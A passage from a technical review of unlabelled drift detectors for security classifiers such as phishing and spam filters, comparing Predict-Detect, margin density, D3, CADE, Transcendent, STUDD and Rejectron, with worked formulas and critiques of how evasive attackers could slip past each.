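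At this malicious share, the hidden detector offers speed but saves few labels. A random sample would do much worse when attacks are rare, but so would the disagreement alarm, as the previous section showed. Sethi and Kantardzic also ran a smaller experiment on streams with 5% and 10% malicious items, mainly to compare ways of choosing which items to label.

### How many features to hide

In the main tests, the detector received half of the features. Sethi and Kantardzic repeated the single-attack test with smaller shares, blanking out the surplus features in the detector's training data. The table gives the results for hiding 10%, 25% and 50% of the features, in that order.

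| Dataset | Accuracy, old split | Accuracy, new split | Alarms, either split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 96%, 91%, 88% | 96%, 95%, 95% | 1, 1, 1 |
| CAPTCHA | 98%, 97%, 97% | 98%, 97%, 97% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Phishing | 92%, 92%, 91% | 93%, 92%, 91% | 2, 1, 1 |
| Digits | 96%, 95%, 94% | 96%, 95%, 94% | 3, 1, 1 |

Hiding fewer features left accuracy the same or slightly higher, except on the synthetic data with the old split, where accuracy was eight points higher with 10% hidden than with 50%. Sethi and Kantardzic still advise against hiding 10% because of the false alarms on the phishing and digits data. Ten percent of the digits' sixteen features is only one or two, and a detector that uses so few will probably make many errors, which also count as disagreement.

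They call the effect of these false alarms minimal compared with the savings in labels. On the digits data, three alarms instead of one would triple the labels needed from 500 to 1,500, or 7.5% of the stream. That is far less than labelling everything, but a large increase for an operator with a fixed label budget.

Hiding 50% repeats the original test, so the last figure in each list also shows how much the results vary. On the synthetic data, the old split scored 88% here and 85.4% in the first test, and on the digits data it scored 94% and 91.8%. These differences are about as large as the average gap of 2.4 points between the old and new splits in the single-attack test. The paper gives no standard deviations for these results, so that gap could partly be chance. The new split has somewhat firmer support from the five-attack test, where it scored higher on all four datasets, though by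 only 0.3 points on the CAPTCHA data.

### Can security data be split in two?

Sethi and Kantardzic used five security datasets to find out how many accurate classifiers a dataset's features can support. These were the CAPTCHA and phishing data, two spam collections with 499 features each, and NSL-KDD, which has 37,041 network connections with 122 features. The researchers ranked the features, dealt them into two, three or more sets, and trained a linear support vector machine on each set. They recorded the accuracy of the least accurate classifier.

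With two sets, the loss was about a point or less on every dataset except phishing. With three sets, the worst model lost 8.1 points on the phishing data and 6 on NSL-KDD, but no more than 1.3 on the others. An operator who tolerates a ten-point loss can split the spam collections into ten sets, the CAPTCHA data into nine, NSL-KDD into four and the phishing data into three. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that more than three sets are reasonable, but the phishing data do not support this conclusion.

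They see this as room for a larger system, with one group of models making predictions and another group watching. Splitting the features in two is feasible on these datasets, but the test used ordinary cross-validation on data without any attack, so it measures only how accurate each half is before an attack. Two halves with overlapping features, such as the address length and the number of slashes, could pass this test and still fail together under attack. A better test would change the visible features as a real attacker would and measure how many of the hidden ones stay unchanged. The simulated attacks don't show this either, because the simulated attacker sets each feature's value directly, which a real phisher building a page can't always do.

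### An attacker suited to the defence

The comparison with margin density (MD3) is less fair than it looks, because the simulated attacker in effect tests its probes against a copy of MD3 before attacking. MD3 raises an alarm when an ensemble of fifty linear support vector machines, each trained on half of the features, becomes uncertain about more items than usual. The attacker has its own ensemble of fifty such machines and discards the probes that make it uncertain.

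Sethi and colleagues measured the share of successful attacks that fell into the uncertain region of an ensemble like MD3's, with and without the filter. The filter cut this share from 62% to 19% on the phishing data, from 73% to 22% on the digits, and from 28% to 1% on the synthetic data. MD3 might well have detected a less careful attacker. In their 2017 paper, Sethi and Kantardzic found MD3 about as accurate as a fully labelled tracker on other kinds of drift, with fewer false alarms than a detector that compares feature distributions.

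The tests show that the margin density method (MD3) fails against an attacker who knows how it works, and that Predict-Detect detects that attacker. Testing a defence this way is good practice, but the tests did not include an attacker who knew how Predict-Detect works, so they leave open what such an attacker could do. The attacker in the tests learns only from the predictor's answers, does not suspect that a second model exists, has no legitimate data of its own and does not try to guess the hidden features.

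The attacker's behaviour over time also favours the defence. After the system retrains, the attacker sends about 9,000 more of the same blocked items before it starts probing again. A real attacker would see the rejections and could respond much sooner. The simulated attacker also remembers nothing from one round to the next, so the test includes the benefit of a new split but not its main risk, which is that an attacker could combine what it learns over several rounds. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge this difference and describe the new split as suited to several independent attackers.

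### Familiar traffic and instant labels

AP-Stream draws its legitimate items from a fixed pool, which comes from the same data that trained the models. A stream of 20,000 items needs 10,000 legitimate ones, but the synthetic dataset has only 500 items across both classes, so each legitimate item must appear at least twenty times on average. Even in the phishing data, the largest set, each legitimate page must appear more than four times on average in the five-attack test. The models are therefore hardly ever tested on new legitimate items. In a live service, new kinds of legitimate pages would probably cause more disagreement and more false alarms than in the tests.

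The tests also use an ideal oracle, which labels 500 or 1,000 items instantly and without mistakes. If 2,000 more items arrived while analysts worked through the batch, another 1,000 attacks would get through. In the single-attack test, this would lower accuracy by five points, more than the average gap between Predict-Detect and the fully labelled tracker. The delay would also hurt the tracker. Wrong labels could do lasting damage because the system retrains only on the newly labelled items. Sethi and Kantardzic leave attacks on the retraining data and on the labelling process to future research.

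### Missing comparisons

MD3 is the only competing detector in the stream tests that works without labels. Sethi and colleagues also tested other classifier designs against simulated probing attacks, but in fixed batches, without alarms or retraining. These included a one-class classifier, which learns a tight boundary around legitimate data and rejects everything outside it. On the CAPTCHA data, 88% of attacks got past it, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier. But 23% of the attacks against it landed in the region typical of legitimate data, compared with 1% for the ordinary classifier. This supports the worry that attackers learn to imitate legitimate data more closely when they face stricter classifiers.

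They also tested a classifier that randomises its answers when the members of its ensemble disagree. It reduced a naive attacker's success by 22.9% on average, but an attacker who submitted each probe five times and kept only those the classifier always accepted regained 16.7%. These experiments support hiding information from the attacker, but they don't show how the other designs would have performed over a whole stream with labelling and retraining.

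Sethi and Kantardzic published the stream results in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*. All the accuracy figures come from the group that designed the framework and wrote the attacker used to test it. There is no known independent replication or later comparison of Predict-Detect with newer drift detectors.

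## Which warning signals can a detector read from unlabelled data?

Predict-Detect measures how often two models disagree. Other detectors use the same unlabelled stream to measure how far recent items have moved from older ones, or a model's confidence in its prediction for each recent item. The detectors differ in how much computation they need and which attacks they miss.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

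The most direct method compares histograms. The Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method of Ditzler and Polikar, which Sethi and Kantardzic used as a rival to their own detector in 2017, takes a chunk of N older items and a chunk of N recent ones. It sorts each feature's values into √N bins. For one feature, the distance between the two chunks is

H = √[ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ],

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of older and recent items in bin i. H is 0 if the two histograms are identical and √2 if they don't overlap at all. The detector averages H over all features and raises an alarm when the average rises too far.

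Suppose the share of pages with a short address rises from 50% to 80%. With two bins, short and long, H is 0.32 for that feature. If the other 45 features in the phishing data have not changed, the average over all 46 is 0.007, so a change in a single feature barely affects the average.

The detector also gives every feature the same weight, including those the predictor hardly uses. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on six datasets. In the second half of each one, they exchanged the values of the least informative quarter of the features within one class. The predictor's accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points, but the Hellinger detector raised twelve alarms, at least one on every dataset, while a tracker with access to every label raised none.

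A classifier can make the comparison instead. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier* (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019) proposes the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), which keeps a window of w older items followed by a smaller number, ρw, of newer ones. D3 marks the older items 0 and the newer ones 1, then trains a logistic regression (a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) to tell them apart. The marks depend only on the order of arrival, so nobody has to label the data.

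D3 measures how well its classifier separates old items from new ones by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen new item gets a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation. If the AUC reaches a threshold τ, D3 raises an alarm and discards the w oldest items. Otherwise it discards only the ρw oldest. In both cases it waits for the window to fill before it checks again.

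D3's default settings are w = 100, ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.70, so every ten items it compares the ten new items with 100 old ones. With so few new items, the AUC varies a lot by chance. If nothing has changed and the classifier scores items it was not trained on, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.096. The threshold τ is then about two standard deviations above 0.5, so roughly 2% of checks would exceed it, or about one false alarm per 500 items. The algorithm as printed scores the same items it trained on, which would cause many more false alarms. One of the test datasets has 54 features, and with that many, a logistic regression could often separate 10 items from 100 even if nothing had changed.

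D3 also has trouble with small attacks. Suppose a share m of the new items are attack pages that the logistic regression recognises perfectly, while all the others look like the old traffic. The best possible AUC is then

0.5 + m/2,

which reaches 0.70 only when 40% of the new items are attacks. The figure falls to about 23% if the attack pages replace an equal share of older malicious pages, because the disappearance of those pages also helps to tell new from old. An attack that makes up 5% of otherwise unchanged traffic would produce an AUC of 0.525, far too close to 0.5 to notice.

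An attacker could also change the malicious pages slowly. D3 compares recent items with the hundred just before them, so a change spread over several thousand items would look small at every check. D3 can also miss some changes in how features combine. Suppose the old pages had either a short address and a new domain or a long address and an old domain, in equal numbers, and the recent pages reverse the pairing. Each feature is still split evenly, so separate histograms would show no change. A weighted sum of the features could not separate old pages from recent ones either. Gözüaçık and colleagues acknowledge that logistic regression finds only linear patterns and plan to try other classifiers.

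D3 was tested on eight streams as an aid to a decision tree that learns continuously and resets itself whenever the detector raises an alarm. The tree was most accurate with D3 on five streams and with ADWIN on the other three. ADWIN is a label-based detector that compares the predictor's results in an older and a newer window. D3's average rank was 1.38 against 2.25 for ADWIN. This difference was not statistically significant, but D3 was significantly better than two other label-based detectors.

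This result is less impressive than it sounds for a method without labels. The decision tree received each item's true label immediately after classifying it, so the test measured whether D3 chose good moments to reset the tree, not how many labels it would save. Gözüaçık and colleagues also chose D3's default settings after trying up to 175 combinations on these datasets, while the competing methods ran with their standard settings.

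D3 needs little compute on a modest stream, because each check fits a small model to 110 items. But at a million items a day, it would train about 100,000 such models daily.

### Margin density

Comparing inputs alone does not show whether a shift will cause the predictor to make errors. Sethi and Kantardzic shifted the same synthetic data by the same distance in two directions, towards the predictor's decision boundary and away from it. The Hellinger distance between the original and shifted data, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.58 both times, but only the shift towards the boundary caused errors.

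Their alternative, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), counts the items that fall near the boundary. For a linear support vector machine, the boundary is the set of points where the score w·x + b is zero. The sign of the score gives the class. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that most items of one class score above +1 and most items of the other below −1. The strip between these values is the margin, which has a width of 2/‖w‖, and an item counts towards margin density if

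|w·x + b| ≤ 1.

A page with a score of +3 is clearly on the legitimate side, while one with a score of +0.4 is also accepted but lies in the margin. The margin density changed by 0.42 when the data shifted towards the boundary and by only 0.04 when they shifted away.

Decision trees have no such strip, so MD3 builds a pseudo-margin from an ensemble. In the 2017 tests it trained twenty trees, each on a random half of the features. If p(legitimate) and p(phishing) are the average probabilities that the trees give an item, the item lies in the pseudo-margin when

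|p(legitimate) − p(phishing)| ≤ 0.5.

With simple votes, a page counts if the trees split 14 to 6, a difference of 0.4, but not if they split 17 to 3, a difference of 0.7.

This works as long as an attack changes only some of the informative features. The trees that use those features then make errors and the others don't, so the trees disagree. For the same reason, the method needs a model that spreads its weight over many features. When Sethi and Kantardzic used a logistic regression trained to rely on as few features as possible, MD3 raised no alarm on the phishing data and accuracy was the same as with no retraining.

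Predict-Detect later used the same alarm rule, with disagreement in place of margin density. The rule counts falls in margin density as well as rises. This proved necessary when Sethi and Kantardzic changed the most informative features in six datasets, because the support vector machine's margin density rose on three of them and fell on the other three.

Another of their experiments used synthetic data with twenty features, five of which carried no information about the class. They shifted one class on more and more features, beginning with the five useless ones. The Hellinger distance rose as soon as the first useless feature shifted. The ensemble's average uncertainty, which other detectors track, rose when the first informative feature shifted. Margin density reacted when six informative features had shifted, and the ensemble began to make errors at the seventh. On these data, margin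 density therefore gave a warning just before the errors began and did not react to the earlier, harmless shifts.

### Results on natural drift

The strongest evidence for MD3 comes from six streams whose drift was not simulated. Four are security datasets: two of email spam, one of phishing pages and one of network connections (NSL-KDD). The other two, electricity prices and forest cover, are common drift benchmarks. Sethi and Kantardzic trained a linear support vector machine on the first 15% of each stream and retrained it when an alarm was confirmed. The table gives accuracy, with the share of items labelled after the initial training in brackets.

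| Stream | Never retrained | All items labelled | MD3, support vector margin | MD3, ensemble | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 90.6% | 87.3% (18.9%) | 89.2% (18.9%) | 80.7% (18.9%) |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% (12.6%) | 92.8% (12.6%) | 92.6% (21.9%) |
| Phishing | 86.9% | 92.9% | 91.7% (5.3%) | 90.8% (5.3%) | 92.8% (21.3%) |
| NSL-KDD | 79.6% | 90.1% | 89.4% (7.9%) | 89.9% (7.9%) | 87.2% (15.8%) |
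| Electricity | 62.3% | 68.4% | 66.9% (13%) | 67.7% (13%) | 66.4% (26%) |
| Forest cover | 62.2% | 74.2% | 71.3% (24.2%) | 75.4% (29.6%) | 74.9% (33.6%) |

On the four security streams, MD3 came within about one percentage point of the fully labelled tracker on average and labelled 11% of the items. The Hellinger detector was about three points behind the tracker and labelled 19%. Most of that gap came from the first spam collection, where it raised as many alarms as MD3 but reacted later.

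These averages rest on very few events. The fully labelled tracker detected only one drift in each of three security streams and two in the phishing data. MD3 detected one of the two phishing drifts. The Hellinger detector detected both, with two false alarms, and finished a point or two ahead of MD3. An operator more concerned about missed attacks than wasted labels could reasonably have preferred it on that stream.

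### Why a confident attack leaves no trace

Margin density counts only items near the boundary, so an attacker can avoid raising it by moving further past the boundary than necessary. Suppose a phishing page starts with a score of −3. The attacker changes a few features until the score is +0.4 and the filter accepts the page, but the page lies in the margin and raises margin density. A few more changes bring the score to +3, where the filter still accepts the page and the detector no longer counts it.

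The attacker sees whether the filter accepts a page, but not the score. Undoing the changes one at a time gives a rough estimate of the score. If the filter still accepts the page whichever change the attacker undoes, the page isn't close to the boundary. The patient attacker in the 2018 simulation filtered its probes for the same purpose.

A short calculation shows why a larger attack doesn't help the detector. Let m be the malicious share of the stream, u the share of attack items that fall in the margin, and v the share of ordinary malicious items that used to fall there. When attack items replace the ordinary ones, margin density changes by

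m(u − v).

If the attacker lowers u to v, the change is zero even when half the stream is malicious. But in Predict-Detect, a larger attack usually raises disagreement between the two classifiers.

Sethi and Kantardzic had already tested this case in 2017. In one of their synthetic tests, both features shifted together across the boundary. Errors rose by 50 percentage points, while margin density changed by 0.05 for the support vector machine and not at all for the ensemble. The Hellinger distance rose to 0.69, its second-highest value in these tests. Sethi and Kantardzic called such a shift rare in real applications and left it to detectors specialised in new kinds of data, but by 2018 they expected a patient attacker to cause it on purpose. A detector that compares input distributions might have detected the attacks that margin density missed, at least at the 50% malicious share in their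 streams.

### CADE and the distance to known classes

A window-based alarm doesn't identify which pages analysts should examine. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes two detectors, CADE and Transcendent, that score each item individually. The paper assumes that an operator sends analysts a fixed number of the most unusual items, 500 in most of its experiments.

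CADE uses an autoencoder, a type of neural network. Its encoder compresses an item into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and its decoder tries to rebuild the item from that list. During training, CADE penalises poor reconstructions and applies a contrastive loss, which penalises embeddings that are far apart for items of the same class or close together for items of different classes. Legitimate and malicious items then form separate clusters. The contrastive loss needs labelled training data, but live items need no labels.

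For each class i, CADE computes the centroid, which is the average embedding of the training items in that class. It measures the distance dᵢ from a new item to the centroid and compares it with d̃ᵢ, the median distance among the training items:

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / (b · Mᵢ).

Mᵢ measures how much the training distances vary, and b is a constant. The item's overall score is the smallest Aᵢ, so the item counts as drifting only if it is unusual for every class.

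Yang and colleagues print d̃ᵢ itself in the place of Mᵢ, which is probably a slip. Scores of this kind normally use the median absolute deviation, the median gap between the training distances and d̃ᵢ, with b = 1.4826. Suppose the legitimate training pages have a median distance of 1.0 and a median absolute deviation of 0.1, and the phishing pages have 2.0 and 0.2. A new page lies 1.9 from the legitimate centroid and 5.0 from the phishing centroid. Its scores are

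- 0.9 / (1.4826 × 0.1) = 6.1 for the legitimate class
- 3.0 / (1.4826 × 0.2) = 10.1 for the phishing class

The overall score is 6.1, above the common cut-off of 3.5, so CADE flags the page as drifting. With the formula as printed, the smallest score would be 0.6, so CADE would not flag the page even though it is almost twice as far from the legitimate centroid as usual.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a page exactly on the legitimate centroid has a distance of 0 but a score of 6.7, so CADE would treat it as more unusual than the page in the example. A malicious page escapes notice if its distance from the legitimate centroid is typical. A genuine bank's unusual new site may be far from both centroids and use up analysts' time.

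### Transcendent and the rank of an item

Transcendent doesn't need a model of its own. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues developed it from an earlier system called Transcend in *Transcending Transcend* (2020). Both systems adapt conformal prediction, a statistical method that judges a new item by its rank among past ones. The operator chooses a nonconformity measure, a function whose value α is higher for items less typical of a class. For a support vector machine, Barbero and colleagues use the negative of the distance from the boundary, so items closer to the boundary count as less typical.

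The new item's p-value for a class is the share of past items in that class that are at least as untypical:

p = (number of past items with α ≥ α\*) / (number of past items),

where α\* is the new item's own value. Suppose the operator has set aside 25 legitimate and 25 phishing pages for calibration. Eight of the legitimate pages are at least as untypical of their class as the new page would be, so its p-value for that class is 8/25 = 0.32. For phishing, two pages out of 25 are, which gives 0.08. If the filter calls the page legitimate, then

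- credibility is the p-value of the predicted class, 0.32
- confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class, 1 − 0.08 = 0.92

Confidence can be high for an item unlike anything the filter has seen. A page with p-values of 0.02 for legitimate and 0.01 for phishing has a confidence of 0.99, because it doesn't look like phishing. Its credibility is only 0.02, because it doesn't look legitimate either. Barbero and colleagues therefore treat low credibility as the main sign of drift. Yang and colleagues describe a score that multiplies confidence by credibility, which gives 0.29 for the first page and 0.02 for this one.

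If the credibility is below a threshold for the predicted class, Transcendent rejects the prediction and quarantines the item for closer examination. To set the thresholds, Barbero and colleagues classify past items with known labels and search for the values that give the most accurate predictions among the items kept, while rejecting less than 15%. Without this limit, the system could reach near-perfect accuracy by rejecting almost everything. Credibility is a p-value, which is a rank, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects about a tenth of ordinary items even if nothing has changed.

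Quarantine quickly produces more items than analysts can label. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At a rejection rate of 15%, that is enough to label every rejected item only if the stream has at most about 530 items a day. On a larger stream, the operator could track the share of rejected items as a drift signal and label a sample of the rejected items.

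The original Transcend was also too slow to use. It removed each training item in turn, retrained the classifier on the rest and calculated the item's p-value. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would take 1.9 years of processor time for a classifier that trains in ten minutes. Setting aside a single calibration set, as in the example, cuts this to 11.5 hours, but it leaves fewer items to train on and makes the results depend on how the data happen to be split. Another version divides the training data into several parts, trains one model for each and combines the models' votes on whether to accept a prediction, which takes 36.6 hours.

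Barbero and colleagues also found that Transcend's original test had been too easy, because the test used one collection of Android apps for training and another for testing, which made the drift unusually large. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between training and test data, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit, was 697 in that test. It averaged 190 in their own collection of about 259,000 apps from 2014 to 2018. They report that Transcendent outperformed earlier rejection methods on this harder collection.

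The support vector version, however, has the same weakness as margin density. Its nonconformity measure depends only on the distance from the boundary, so an item becomes more credible as it moves further into the legitimate region. A phishing page deeper in that region than every legitimate calibration page would have a credibility of 1.0, even if it resembled no legitimate page. A measure based on the distance from the legitimate centroid would give the same page a credibility near zero.

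### A student that imitates the predictor

STUDD, a method by Vitor Cerqueira and co-authors, adds a student model that imitates the predictor. The predictor learns from true labels, and the student then learns from the same items with the predictor's answers as its targets. Both classify the live stream. The student has learned to imitate the predictor only on data like the training data, so the two should disagree more often when the data change. A standard change test can then raise an alarm, such as the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up how far recent disagreements lie above their running average.

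Suppose the student disagrees with the predictor on 3% of ordinary pages and on 25% of the unusual pages in a campaign. If the campaign makes up a fifth of the traffic, the overall disagreement rate rises from 3% to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25% = 7.4%. The method needs labels only for the original training, and running the student takes about as much computation as running a second predictor.

STUDD's student must not match the predictor too closely. If both models are linear and the student learns exactly the same weights, they agree on every possible item and the alarm never sounds. A more basic weakness against attackers is that the student uses the same features as the predictor and learns from its answers, which is the information an attacker gets by probing. The simulated attacker's ensemble in the Louisville tests was in effect such a student, and the operator's student would probably agree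 with the predictor on most items that passed the attacker's filter. Predict-Detect avoids this weakness by training its hidden model on other features.

### The Prediction Uncertainty Index needs labels

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, propose a signal that can change before the error rate does. If f_y(x) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true class y of an item x, the Prediction Uncertainty Index is

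u = 1 − f_y(x).

A predictor may correctly classify two legitimate pages, one with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.55. Both predictions count the same in the error rate, but their indices are 0.05 and 0.45. If more pages resemble the second one, the index rises while the error rate stays the same.

Despite its name, the index cannot be computed from unlabelled data, because its formula contains the true class. Using the predicted class instead would remove the need for labels, but the index would no longer be useful against attackers. For example, a phishing page that the predictor calls legitimate with a probability of 0.98 has an index of 0.98 under the original formula. With the predicted class, its index would be 0.02, which is typical of a safe, ordinary page.

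With labels available, the detector divides recent items into an older and a newer window. In each window, it counts the correctly classified items in each range of u and puts all misclassified items into one group. A chi-square test then checks whether the two windows differ by more than chance. Suppose each window has 200 items. The older one contains 160 correct items with low u, 30 with high u and 10 errors, while the newer one contains 130, 60 and 10. The error rate is 5% in both, but the chi-square statistic is 13.1, and a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 700 cases.

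Lu and colleagues prove that the error rates must be equal if these counts have the same proportions in both windows. This follows almost directly because one of the counts is the number of errors. They also try every point at which the items can be divided and use the smallest p-value, without correcting for the number of tests. As they state, the significance level applies to each test separately, so the overall rate of false alarms will be higher.

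### How the signals compare

The published accuracy figures don't show which of these detectors is better, because the tests differ too much. On the electricity data, D3 reached 86.7% and MD3 about 67%, but even the fully labelled tracker in the MD3 test reached only 68.4%. That tracker retrained a linear model only after alarms, whereas the decision tree in the D3 test learned from the label of every item. So nearly all of the gap between D3 and MD3 probably comes from the classifiers and the labels they received. A useful comparison would give each detector the same classifier, the same label budget and an attacker who knows which detector is in use.

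An attacker who probes the predictor sees only its answers, so what they can learn about a signal depends on how the detector calculates it. The answers are enough to build a good imitation of the predictor, which the attacker can use to estimate margin density or a student's behaviour. The answers reveal much less about which kinds of legitimate page are common, which D3 and CADE depend on, but an attacker could still get that information from public pages. Transcendent has an additional leak if it holds rejected items back, because the attacker can then see which submissions go through and probe the detector itself.

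| Detector | Signal | True labels for live items | Unit judged | Can an attacker learn the signal by probing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance, D3 | Difference between older and recent inputs | No | Window | Hardly, but public data can help |
| MD3 | Share of items near the decision boundary | No | Window | Yes |
| CADE | Distance from the centroids of known classes | No | Item | Hardly, but public data can help |
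| Transcendent | Rank among past items of the predicted class | No | Item | Yes, if it uses the distance from the boundary or visibly rejects items |
| STUDD | Disagreement between the predictor and its student | No | Window | Yes |
| Prediction Uncertainty Index | Probability given to the true class | Yes | Window | Yes, but labels still reveal successful attacks |
| Predict-Detect | Disagreement between the predictor and a hidden model | No | Window | Not from the predictor's answers alone |

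## Which changes cannot be seen without labels?

MD3, CADE and the other label-free detectors use only the inputs and models' outputs on them, so none of them can detect a change that alters the true labels but leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Two streams with the same inputs

The basic example is the fraudsters who bought a small online shop and left its pages unchanged. Two streams could consist entirely of pages from such shops, with honest owners running the shops in the first stream and fraudsters running those in the second. Every page would be legitimate in the first stream and malicious in the second, so a filter that accepts all the pages would always be right in the first and always wrong in the second.

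A label-free detector bases its decision on the pages' features, models' answers and possibly random numbers. All of these have the same distribution in both streams, so the detector is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. Alarms are false in the first stream and correct in the second, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate. A detector that gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks would therefore detect a complete failure of the filter in 5% of weeks. Collecting more pages doesn't help, because their features also have the same distribution in both streams.

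The argument extends to inputs that change a little. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For any label-free detector,

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance,

where the distance is between the samples that the detector would see with and without the change. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind for models that rank shares. It covers detectors that see only predicted errors, and shows that they do no better than chance if the inputs keep their distribution.

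The same inequality limits the detection of rare attacks. If an attack makes up 0.1% of a stream, 90.5% of 100-item samples contain no attack items. A detector that looks at 100 items and has a 5% false alarm rate can therefore detect the attack at most 14.5% of the time, even if it recognises every attack item it sees.

When inputs and labels change together, a detector without labels can still notice the change in the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore treats drift as detectable without labels when the inputs change, either alone or together with the labels. In theory, some detectors can find any change in the inputs under broad conditions. The usual ones cannot, and *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that some streams drift without triggering them.

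Even with labels, a detector can miss changes if it tracks only the predictor's errors. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) shows that no such detector works for every stream, and that a model's errors need not follow the drift. For example, a filter may stop misclassifying one group of pages and start misclassifying another group of the same size, so the error rate stays the same even though the labels have changed. This matters to a researcher who wants to find every change, but much less to an operator who only wants to know whether the filter has become worse.

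### Why accuracy estimates need an assumption

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers an operator who knows the full distributions of the labelled training data and the new, unlabelled inputs. Even this operator can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the change leaves a single possible P(Y|X) for that data.

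Two common assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose half of the training pages are phishing, and 90% of legitimate pages and 40% of phishing pages have short addresses. A filter that accepts pages with short addresses and rejects the rest misclassifies 25% of the training pages. The share of pages with short addresses later rises from 65% to 80%.

- Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so a page with a short address is as likely as before to be phishing. The error rate rises to 27.5%.
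- Under label shift, each class looks the same as before, but the classes have different shares. Phishing must have fallen from 50% to 20% of the pages, and the error rate falls to 16%.

The unlabelled data fit both explanations equally well, so an alarm would be correct under only one of them. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method can work for every kind of shift.

Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test items above it equals the predictor's accuracy on those items. The share of new items above the threshold is then the accuracy estimate. On image and text benchmarks, they found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. An attacker who sends only malicious items that the predictor accepts with high confidence would defeat it. If the predictor was 95% accurate before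 the attack and such items make up half the stream, the estimate would be about 97%, but the predictor would be wrong on more than half of the items.

### What the attacker's constraints reveal

Adversarial drift allows an assumption that ordinary drift does not. Only the malicious pages change, and a phishing page remains a phishing page when its author shortens the address. Let m be the malicious share of the stream, l(x) the distribution of legitimate items and a(x) the distribution of malicious ones. The operator sees only the mixture

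p(x) = (1 − m) · l(x) + m · a(x).

If l(x) stays the same, any change in p(x) beyond chance must come from the malicious items, either because their number has changed or because they look different.

The operator can even work out a minimum for the malicious share. Suppose 90% of legitimate pages have a domain more than a year old, but only 60% of today's pages do. Legitimate pages can then make up at most two thirds of the stream, because 90% of two thirds is 60%. At least a third of the pages must be malicious. In general,

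m ≥ 1 − the smallest value of p(x)/l(x).

If many honest shops open new sites before Christmas, l(x) changes and the operator would count them as attackers.

Data nullification reduces this minimum to zero, because it gives malicious items the same distribution as legitimate ones. Suppose that yesterday's 1,000 pages included 100 phishing pages, almost all of which the filter blocked, and that all of today's 1,000 pages look legitimate. The attackers may have given up and 100 more legitimate pages arrived instead, or they may have sent 100 perfect copies of legitimate pages. Both would produce the same stream, so a detector without labels can notice that the old phishing pages have gone but cannot tell which happened.

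### Abstaining where equally good rules disagree

A detector can have a provable guarantee when the stream has changed but the attacker's items do not perfectly copy legitimate ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that works even if an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm chooses the new items. No fixed classifier can guarantee a low error rate in this setting, because an attacker who has found one page that the filter misclassifies can send it thousands of times. The method therefore lets the classifier abstain, and uses the whole unlabelled batch to decide which items to reject.

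Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training items and a batch of n unlabelled ones:

1. Train a classifier h that makes as few errors as possible on the training items.
2. Among all classifiers of the same type, find the one, c, with the highest score s(c). The score is the share of the batch that consists of items not yet rejected on which c and h disagree, minus Λ times the share of training items on which they disagree.
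3. If s(c) is at most ε, stop. Otherwise reject every item on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

The weight Λ is normally n + 1. A single disagreement on the training items then outweighs disagreement on the entire batch, so c has to agree with h on all the training items. Ordinary training can find c. The operator copies each training item Λ times with h's label, adds each remaining batch item once with the opposite of h's label, and trains a classifier on the result.

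In the earlier two-feature example, the predictor checks only X1. A rule that checks only X2 fits the training data equally well but classifies the attack item (1,0) differently. If the batch contains enough of these items, Rejectron will find such a rule and reject them.

The proof depends on the true labelling rule being one of the candidates for c. That rule agrees with h on every training item. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would score above ε, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training item, so it seldom rejects new items from the same source. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

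Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that Rejectron accepts and misclassifies and the share of ordinary items that it rejects are at most

ε\* = √[(2d/n) · log₂(2n)] + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one, so it is 47 for the phishing data, which has 46 features. With 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled pages, ε\* is about 37%. With a million of each, it is about 4.4%.

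Even 4.4% is not much use against rare attacks. If one page in a thousand is malicious, Rejectron could accept every phishing page and still meet the guarantee. A better algorithm could not improve the bound much, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some types of classifier, the sum of the two shares can't shrink faster than √(d/n). Halving that sum takes about four times as many labelled and unlabelled items.

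The guarantee has three main requirements:

- The labelling rule must stay the same, which rules out the shop that changed hands.
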